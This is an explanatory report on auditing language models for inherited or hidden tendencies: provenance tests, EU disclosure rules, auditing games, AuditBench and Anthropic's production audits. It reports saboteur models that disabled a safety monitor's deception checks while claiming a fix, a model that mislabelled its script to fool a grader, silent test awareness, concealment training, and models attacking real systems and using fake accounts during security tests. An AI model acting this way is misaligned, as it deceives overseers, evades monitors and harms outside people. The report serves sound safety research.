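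Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that withstands shuffling and also works on models with different architectures. The second test reliably separated related from unrelated models, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

Both tests need the weights of both models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the original model's training order and the suspected descendant's output probabilities. Models memorize late training examples slightly better than early ones, and their descendants inherit this pattern. An unrelated model should not show the pattern if the original developer shuffled the data. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, the chance that an unrelated model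 would match the training order as closely was about one in 100 million or less.

An auditor who doesn't have the training order can compare the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether the suspected descendant agrees with the parent more often than with unrelated control models. The choice of controls matters because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant.

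A negative result doesn't rule out a hidden trait. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even when one was trained on the other's outputs. Their tests can therefore confirm which weights a student started from, but not which model taught it. Hidden traits also sometimes pass between models with different starting weights.

### What developers have to disclose

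The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. A provider that used synthetic data must name any models on the market that generated it, and give some information about any others, including its own. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model must name the original model.

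A completed summary would therefore give an auditor some of the lineage, including a commercial teacher's name, but not enough to investigate Tutor 2. In the template, providers report the amount of data only in three very broad ranges, and they don't have to include the exact mix of sources, the order of training or any checkpoints. The EU's AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on specific content.

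Providers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five as of 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU could not yet enforce the rule, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers may let the regulator examine some models more closely, but they don't give independent auditors routine access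 to weights or full training records.

Some developers, including the makers of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, publish far more than the law requires. Most open-weight releases include the weights but not the training data, and outsiders have only black-box access to the leading commercial models.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The reported terms don't mention training records or access to weights.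 An auditor might negotiate both, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has neither.

### How much access should auditors have?

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that an auditor's level of access should depend on what the audit is about. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards needs the weights. By the same reasoning, an auditor checking for inherited traits needs the training record.

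Each kind of access has its own risks. Training data may include users' private conversations. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. How a developer chooses and prepares data is also a trade secret, and the Commission limited its template partly to protect such secrets. Diakopoulos notes that an auditor's independence affects the quality of the results, so a company shouldn't be able to protect confidentiality by choosing an auditor who won't ask for much.

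Developers could reduce these risks without refusing access. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The data and weights would stay on the cluster, and the auditor might receive only hashes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a cryptographic alternative, ZkAudit. The developer makes cryptographic commitments to the data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the data and weights. This would suit secretive companies, but Liu and Sharma consider such proofs of training too slow to be practical. One system they cite takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

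The parts of the record that matter most for subliminal learning are among the least sensitive. A developer can give an auditor the teacher's name and version, its system prompt and a hash of the student's starting weights without handing over any user's conversation or a copy of the model. These details reveal something about the company's methods, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could see them without competitors learning them.

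## How often do audits find a tendency planted on purpose?

In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of a contest in which four teams of researchers investigated the same model without knowing its hidden goal. The three teams that could search the model's training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

Researchers have since run similar tests on many more models, mostly using AI agents instead of people as auditors. Success rates vary so much with the tools and the model being audited that no single figure describes how well audits work.

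### A model that aims for high scores

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the model a goal that concerns reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models learn to imitate human judgements, but they make mistakes. A chat model with information about these mistakes could exploit them by giving answers that score well but that users don't want.

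The researchers built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, and give answers a lower score if they advise the user to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model on machine-written articles, memos and paper abstracts that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. No such study exists.
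3. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning.
4. They trained it to keep quiet about all this when questioned. One of the invented errors helped, because it said that reward models give terrible scores to answers that mention flaws in reward models.

The five errors missing from step 3 served as a check, and the finished model exploited them too, although no training had rewarded it for doing so. It also adopted new preferences described in a news article in the prompt, more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to, say, mathematicians. The model had evidently learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

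### Four teams and one model

The plan allowed about three days, but the team that could only send messages got about two. At first the teams could investigate whatever they liked. The organisers would then show them one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and which other habits had the same cause. To win, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them.

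Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the weights, about 80,000 examples from the later training stages and 4.5 million pretraining texts. About 450 of those texts, or one in 10,000, were invented documents about reward models. Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, had neither the weights nor the data. The table shows how long each team took to find the invented documents.

| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
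|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | Odd habits, then SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Odd answers, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. A researcher in New York solved the game before most of the team in California had woken up, so the organisers had the others carry on separately. The researcher had given the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to texts about reward-model errors.

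Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team began the answers with what looked like private notes about things not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those words when it found the documents by luck, through an invented name that also appeared elsewhere in the data.

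Team 4 noticed many of the model's oddities. For example, when the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, its ratings averaged 8.5. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the habits and never found the cause.

Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so the training data probably explains most of the difference between its result and Team 4's. Training data can also help auditors reject explanations. Without it, Team 4 could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit directly, whereas the other teams could see that much of the data looked like ordinary chat.

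Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to show which tools work best. The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, because a few hundred documents explicitly described the tendency planted in the model. A real model's training data may contain no such description.

### Could a search engine have done the same?

Team 1's SAE may have done little more than match one text about strange AI behaviour with another. Marks and colleagues first took the team's success as a sign that SAEs can expose knowledge that a model conceals. They then entered Team 1's sentence into a semantic search, which ranks texts by how similar they are in meaning, and the 20th result was one of the invented documents. The search used a small, unrelated model, so it found the document without any access to the model under audit.

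SAEs did better when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour instead of a description. Their shorter post, also titled *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describes an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. A search of the training data for similar text returns other recipes. But the SAE features that are active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model errors, and steering with such features changes what the model writes. (For some of the errors, the features pushed the model in the opposite direction from the expected one, and the researchers did not know why.)

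After the game, Marks and colleagues tried other techniques. When they had the model write both sides of a conversation, the imaginary user revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of conversations and the assistant did in 0.2%. When the model continued a plain text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of its continuations revealed the secret. Adding random noise to the activations hardly helped, and brief attempts at model diffing and steering with honesty features didn't help.

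The two most successful of these techniques worked on a second version of the model until researchers trained it to conceal its goal. The share of answers that mentioned reward models then fell to nearly zero. This version comes from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and used DPO in place of reinforcement learning.

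The researchers then examined the model with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its features was active when the model recommended a film for no reason, added needless decimals or gave a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents, so the model apparently connected these habits with what it had read about reward models. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew which tendency had been planted and did not run a blind auditing game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

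### Agents as auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An auditing agent can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure how often a method works. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, describes several such agents that Anthropic built in 2025.

One agent played the same game as the human teams, using chat, data search and SAE features, and won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was sticking with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

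Repetition alone would explain some of this gain. If one run succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of ten independent runs will succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is harder on a real model. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each of ten models and brought out the planted behaviour in seven. It produced many suspicious conversations, which a person had to read.

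Bricken and colleagues found that SAEs and semantic search were the most important tools for winning the game. But an SAE helped only if its training data included the invented documents. This need not stop an internal audit, because a developer can train an SAE on its own data. An outside auditor usually doesn't have that data, and if a tendency arose by accident, there may be no documents about it.

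### Finding the goal without the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the game in 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. They then gave an auditing agent different combinations of tools and had another model grade its reports. They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked information about the original game.

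Agents with the NLA could find the hidden goal without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then ran the NLA on its activations. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. The SAE had no feature for reward-model errors and did not reliably help, whatever other tools it was combined with.

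Unexpectedly, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents tended to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so when they had data from those stages, they mostly searched there. Those with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA gave these agents no further advantage and was almost a distraction, but it did help the agents that had all the data.

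The NLA started as a copy of the model with the planted tendency, so its weights already reflected the invented documents. This is a fair method, because an auditor with the weights of a real model could do the same. However, someone in Team 4's position could not use the tool.

The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor wouldn't know beforehand which layer to choose.

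The grading may also have favoured the new method somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the earlier grading rules undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen with the reason for it.

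### AuditBench

Most of these results come from one planted model or close copies of it. AuditBench has 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, so it can show whether a tool works more generally. Sheshadri and colleagues let an auditing agent chat with each model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. They ran 896 audits with each of the 13 resulting sets of tools, 16 for every model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

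When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the results in March 2026, the agent had found the behaviour in about 37% of audits with chat alone, and in more than 50% with the best tools. The later version of their paper gives slightly different figures:

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
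| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by the agent Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them and gave the results to the agent. The same techniques were useless when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

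Success in an audit depended about as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the tools the agent used. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents and half from conversations. The weaker secrecy training gave models discreet answers to imitate, and the stronger kind also penalised confessions. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. On that last group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

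Having the model continue plain text worked best on the document-trained models, succeeding more than 80% of the time. Those models had learned their behaviour from plain text, so the technique may work partly by getting them to repeat their training documents. It would probably be less useful on a model that had never read a description of its own tendency.

White-box tools also helped mainly on easier targets. On models with the weaker secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model was trained on documents, but left it at about 34% if the model was trained on conversations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the success rate was nearly four percentage points lower for agents with white-box tools than for agents with chat alone.

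The one large gain was on models that argue against regulating AI only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. According to the March announcement, activation oracles raised the success rate on these models from 0% to 88%. The later paper reports that, for the document-trained model with weaker secrecy training, 1 of 16 audits succeeded with chat alone and 14 of 16 with the oracles. An SAE, which showed features about AI governance, helped in 8 of 16. But two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16, so an auditor could have done just as well without access to the model's internals.

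Another behaviour, planted in two of the models, was to give nothing but praise to researchers at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. Only a black-box technique made much difference. A helper had the models write the user's messages, and the models often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated different users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

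An extra tool can also make an agent miss something it would otherwise have found. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognised models that put animal welfare first in 37 of 64, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern serious sabotage, which these models did not do.

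### Why good evidence led to wrong answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers give three reasons.

Agents did not use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often began the answer with words the model would probably have written anyway, so they learned nothing new.

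Misleading output also wasted the agents' time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

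Agents often failed to form the right hypothesis even when they had the right evidence. One model with a planted tendency cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents interpreted it as sycophancy.

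A more capable agent might avoid many of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their ranking of tools therefore applies to one small auditor model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A tool that led it into mistakes could be useful to a stronger model or an experienced researcher.

### Five models, three of them saboteurs

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and to help train and test later Claude models. A model that deliberately did this work badly could make those later models less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the company's usual audit would catch such a model.

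The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal systems, and trained three saboteur models from it. These sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave bad advice when they worked on Anthropic's projects. The researchers did not train them to hide this. The other two of the five models were the unmodified starting model and a version with harmless extra training.

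Petri tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, with more than 97% confidence about each saboteur, and he put the chance that each harmless model was a saboteur at less than 50%. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that it had fixed the problem.

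The automated part of the audit, by itself, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but its overall reports and average scores did not expose the other two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a harmless but erratic model gets a misbehaviour score of 2 in all of 2,100 conversations, while a saboteur gets a 2 in 2,080 of them and a 10 in the other 20. The saboteur's average is 2.08, hardly different from 2. Someone who reads the highest-scoring conversations first will see the sabotage straight away, and this is how Bowman found most of his evidence.

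The comparison was harder than usual because the harmless models misbehaved more than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the public one.

In other ways the task was easier than a real audit. Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs, but an auditor of a new model has to consider every kind of fault. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the audit more chances to catch them. The experiment suggests only that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a model that openly sabotaged the company, provided a person reads the worst conversations.

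The audit also missed that one saboteur, when it continued a text outside its usual role as the assistant, wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. Its training examples came from a model with instructions to sabotage, but the researchers had removed those instructions and the model's private reasoning before training. They suggest that the saboteur may have picked up this intention through subliminal learning.

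### Do the scores apply to natural tendencies?

A company that audits a new model wants to know how likely the audit is to find a tendency that nobody planted. It could use AuditBench's success rates to estimate this only if planted and natural tendencies were about equally hard to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that they are.

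Researchers built 61 small models, each with about a billion weights and one of three harmless habits. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. The researchers planted each habit in seven ways. Six of the methods added training to a finished model, using documents, conversations or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data. The seventh put the habit into the preference data that Olmo's developer had used to train the original model, which is closer to how a real tendency might arise.

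A model that shows its habit more often may be easier to audit. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until the model versions with the same habit showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points. They then tried to identify the habits with activation oracles, activation steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

The results still depended heavily on the training method. The researchers also used the models with planted habits as teachers for another 96 student models, in which the habits were usually much harder to find. The table gives the activation oracles' average accuracy.

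| How the model acquired its habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training within the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Each student had a different base model from its teacher's, which should largely rule out subliminal learning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data usually used to plant a habit has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in a model. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may acquire the habit without that trace.

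Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the submarine data with a language model but kept the method and the strength of the habit the same, they found less with the logit lens and steering. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the results. The best and worst methods often differed between habits, and sometimes between base models.

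Even following the advice to mix in unrelated data may not make planted models more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that mixing weakened the traces of fine-tuning. But when Szablewski and colleagues later ran eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

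Audit success also depended on training in AuditBench, which used much larger models. The average success rate fell from 51.3% for the training method that was easiest to audit to 22.2% for the hardest, though the 14 planted behaviours were the same. Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not match its models for how strongly they showed each behaviour, which could explain part of the difference. Their own experiment largely rules out that explanation, but only for harmless habits in models that are tiny by current standards.

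Natural tendencies could well be harder to find than AuditBench's scores suggest. The brand preferences Parikh studied seem to have arisen during the developers' own preference training, and habits from that stage were among the hardest to identify in this experiment. Szablewski and colleagues expect tendencies from even earlier stages to be harder still.

On the other hand, many planted models have been trained to hide their behaviour. A natural tendency may not be hidden this way, so simply asking the model could work better than it does in these tests. AuditBench's document-trained models admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts before secrecy training, and about 2% after the stronger kind of that training.

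## What have these methods found in production models?

Audits of commercial models have no planted answer to check against, so researchers have to confirm each finding some other way.

The evidence for a finding is strong if the finding led researchers to something they could verify without the tool, such as a fault in the training data. It is moderate if a second method gives the same result or an experiment on the model confirms a prediction based on the finding, and weak if it rests on the tool's readings alone. Most of the cases here come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose descriptions of activations often contain false details.

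### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with an NLA during Anthropic's pre-release audit of the model.

In one conversation, the user wrote only in English and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The prompt's mention of vodka does not seem to explain the reply, because the explanations referred to Russian before the model had read that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

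They then examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the explanations for the names of languages. In each case, the language of the eventual answer appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. This is a useful check because explanations with invented details would probably have included the wrong languages too.

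The model seemed fixed on the user's "real" language on almost no evidence, so the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English and mistakenly left the answers untranslated.

Suppose a training example pairs a Russian user's request for a soup recipe, translated into English, with the original Russian answer. The model can predict that answer better if it detects small signs in the English that the user was Russian. After enough examples like this, it might start detecting such signs in any English prompt.

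The researchers later found training data that matched this description. This evidence is strong because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. The paper doesn't report retraining the model without those examples, which would be needed to measure how much of the switching they caused. A simple program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its answer could also have found the fault, but only if someone had thought to run it.

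### Two wrong turns in arithmetic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced a second odd behaviour, which they called "answer thrashing", back to training data. On some maths problems, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the right answer in its written reasoning but kept giving a different one, and it appeared increasingly frustrated. For example, it calculated 24 but wrote 48.

The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems paired with wrong answers, and they used an NLA to investigate. They report that its explanations helped them trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data. The NLA deserves less credit here than in the language-switching case because the researchers already had a hypothesis, and it is easier to find support for an idea in loose descriptions than to get the idea from them.

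Another case shows how a second method can confirm a reading and prevent a false alarm. Anthropic's automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

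The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. An auditor who read only those mentions might have been alarmed, but the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive the user.

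They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The tool's result influenced the final answer, but the early answer influenced it more. The evidence that the model calculated the answer in advance is therefore moderate. The graph doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

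### Suspecting a test without saying so

In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model has access to a fictional company's messages, which show that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be being tested. But one of the NLA's explanations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

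Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation.
2. They ran the NLA on the activation at each of these tokens.
3. Another model checked whether each explanation treated the conversation as a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with this model 97% of the time.
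4. They counted the conversation as "aware" if at least one of the 50 explanations did so.

By this measure, the model was aware that it was being tested in more than 5% of conversations on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its own words. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where it mentioned one in more than 5% of conversations.

The fourth step makes false alarms more likely. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of conversations would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic. Two of them (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just over 5% on an evaluation may not differ from the rate in ordinary use.

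Because nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, the researchers changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked how the measure changed. They steered the model towards or away from its internal representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

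This is moderate evidence that the NLA detects unspoken suspicion, but a score of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

### Why silent suspicion is a problem for behavioural tests

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the runs it classifies as real use, and in none of the runs it classifies as tests. If it classifies 50 of 100 test runs as tests, the tester will see about five harmful actions and report a rate of 5% instead of 10%.

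The tester could read the model's reasoning and discard the runs in which it mentions a test. If the reasoning mentions a test in only ten of the 50 runs where the model suspected one, five harmful actions remain in 90 runs, a rate of 5.6%, which is still far below 10%. The tester can't remove the other 40 because they look just like runs in which the model behaved well without suspecting a test.

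Suspicion of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour. A model that recognises a chemistry question from a benchmark will probably give the same answer as it would to a student. The NLA measure shows which evaluations a tester should worry about, but not how much their results would change if the model treated them as real use.

### A false label for the grader

During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to satisfy the program or model that grades it instead of doing the task. Anthropic found a possible example when it audited Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one training task prohibited macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True".

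Nothing in the model's written output explained this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a trick to mislead it.

The script shows that the model broke the rule and labelled its work falsely. Only the claim about its motive depends on the NLA. The model might have written the label first, intending to follow the rule, and then failed to, so this one transcript is weak evidence of deliberate deception. The steering experiment with odd and even numbers adds a little support, but it used a different model, Opus 4.6, in an artificial setting.

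If the label had fooled the grader, training would have made the model more likely to use similar labels later, and someone who monitored only its written reasoning would have had no warning.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

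Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried the company most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site people use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The September assessment withdraws that explanation and says the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

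Most of the evidence for the new view comes from the model's behaviour. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. The investigators also restarted the model just before it committed to the malicious package and added signs that the network was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs. It abandoned the upload only when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet.

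The investigators also looked for doubts the model hadn't expressed. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model referred to the simulation, the NLA indicated that something was real even though the surrounding text didn't question the simulation. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched comparison.

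Anthropic calls these results inconclusive by themselves, and they are weak. The assessment gives no comparison rate for the NLA result, so it is hard to tell whether 19% is a lot. Some of the explanations may have described only what was on the screen. For example, one described a real payment page having loaded, but a good imitation would look the same.

The NLA also described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers to the investigators' follow-up questions. For example, it described one answer as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be a plain summary, since the model was writing out reasons to continue. The same search on another of the four incidents, which involved an unreleased research model, allowed a better comparison. The signal of rationalising appeared in ten of 210 answers in which that model said it would stop for a real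 target but then carried on. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped.

The investigators say they trust the interpretability results less than the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have less experience with interpretability. But written reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because references to a simulation in the reasoning led it to conclude that the activity was permitted. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

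### Did newer models improve, or recognise the test?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported another incident in August, in which it had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, as was then normal in its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

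Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or the newer models' greater awareness that they were being evaluated.

Anthropic's own simulations for the September assessment have a related problem. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where their output correctly described the environment as fake. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might do things it would refuse to do on a real network, so its test results could look worse than its real behaviour, as well as better.

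### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, the model's tendency to read evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no single root cause.

A language model flagged milder forms of the habit in roughly 2% to 4% of reinforcement-learning episodes from five recent models. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5, the model noticed a rule but argued that the tests wouldn't check it. The rate didn't rise during training for any of the five, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding the habit. But the link between these mild cases and the break-ins is unclear, because a model's rate in training didn't reliably match its score on a test for more serious cases.

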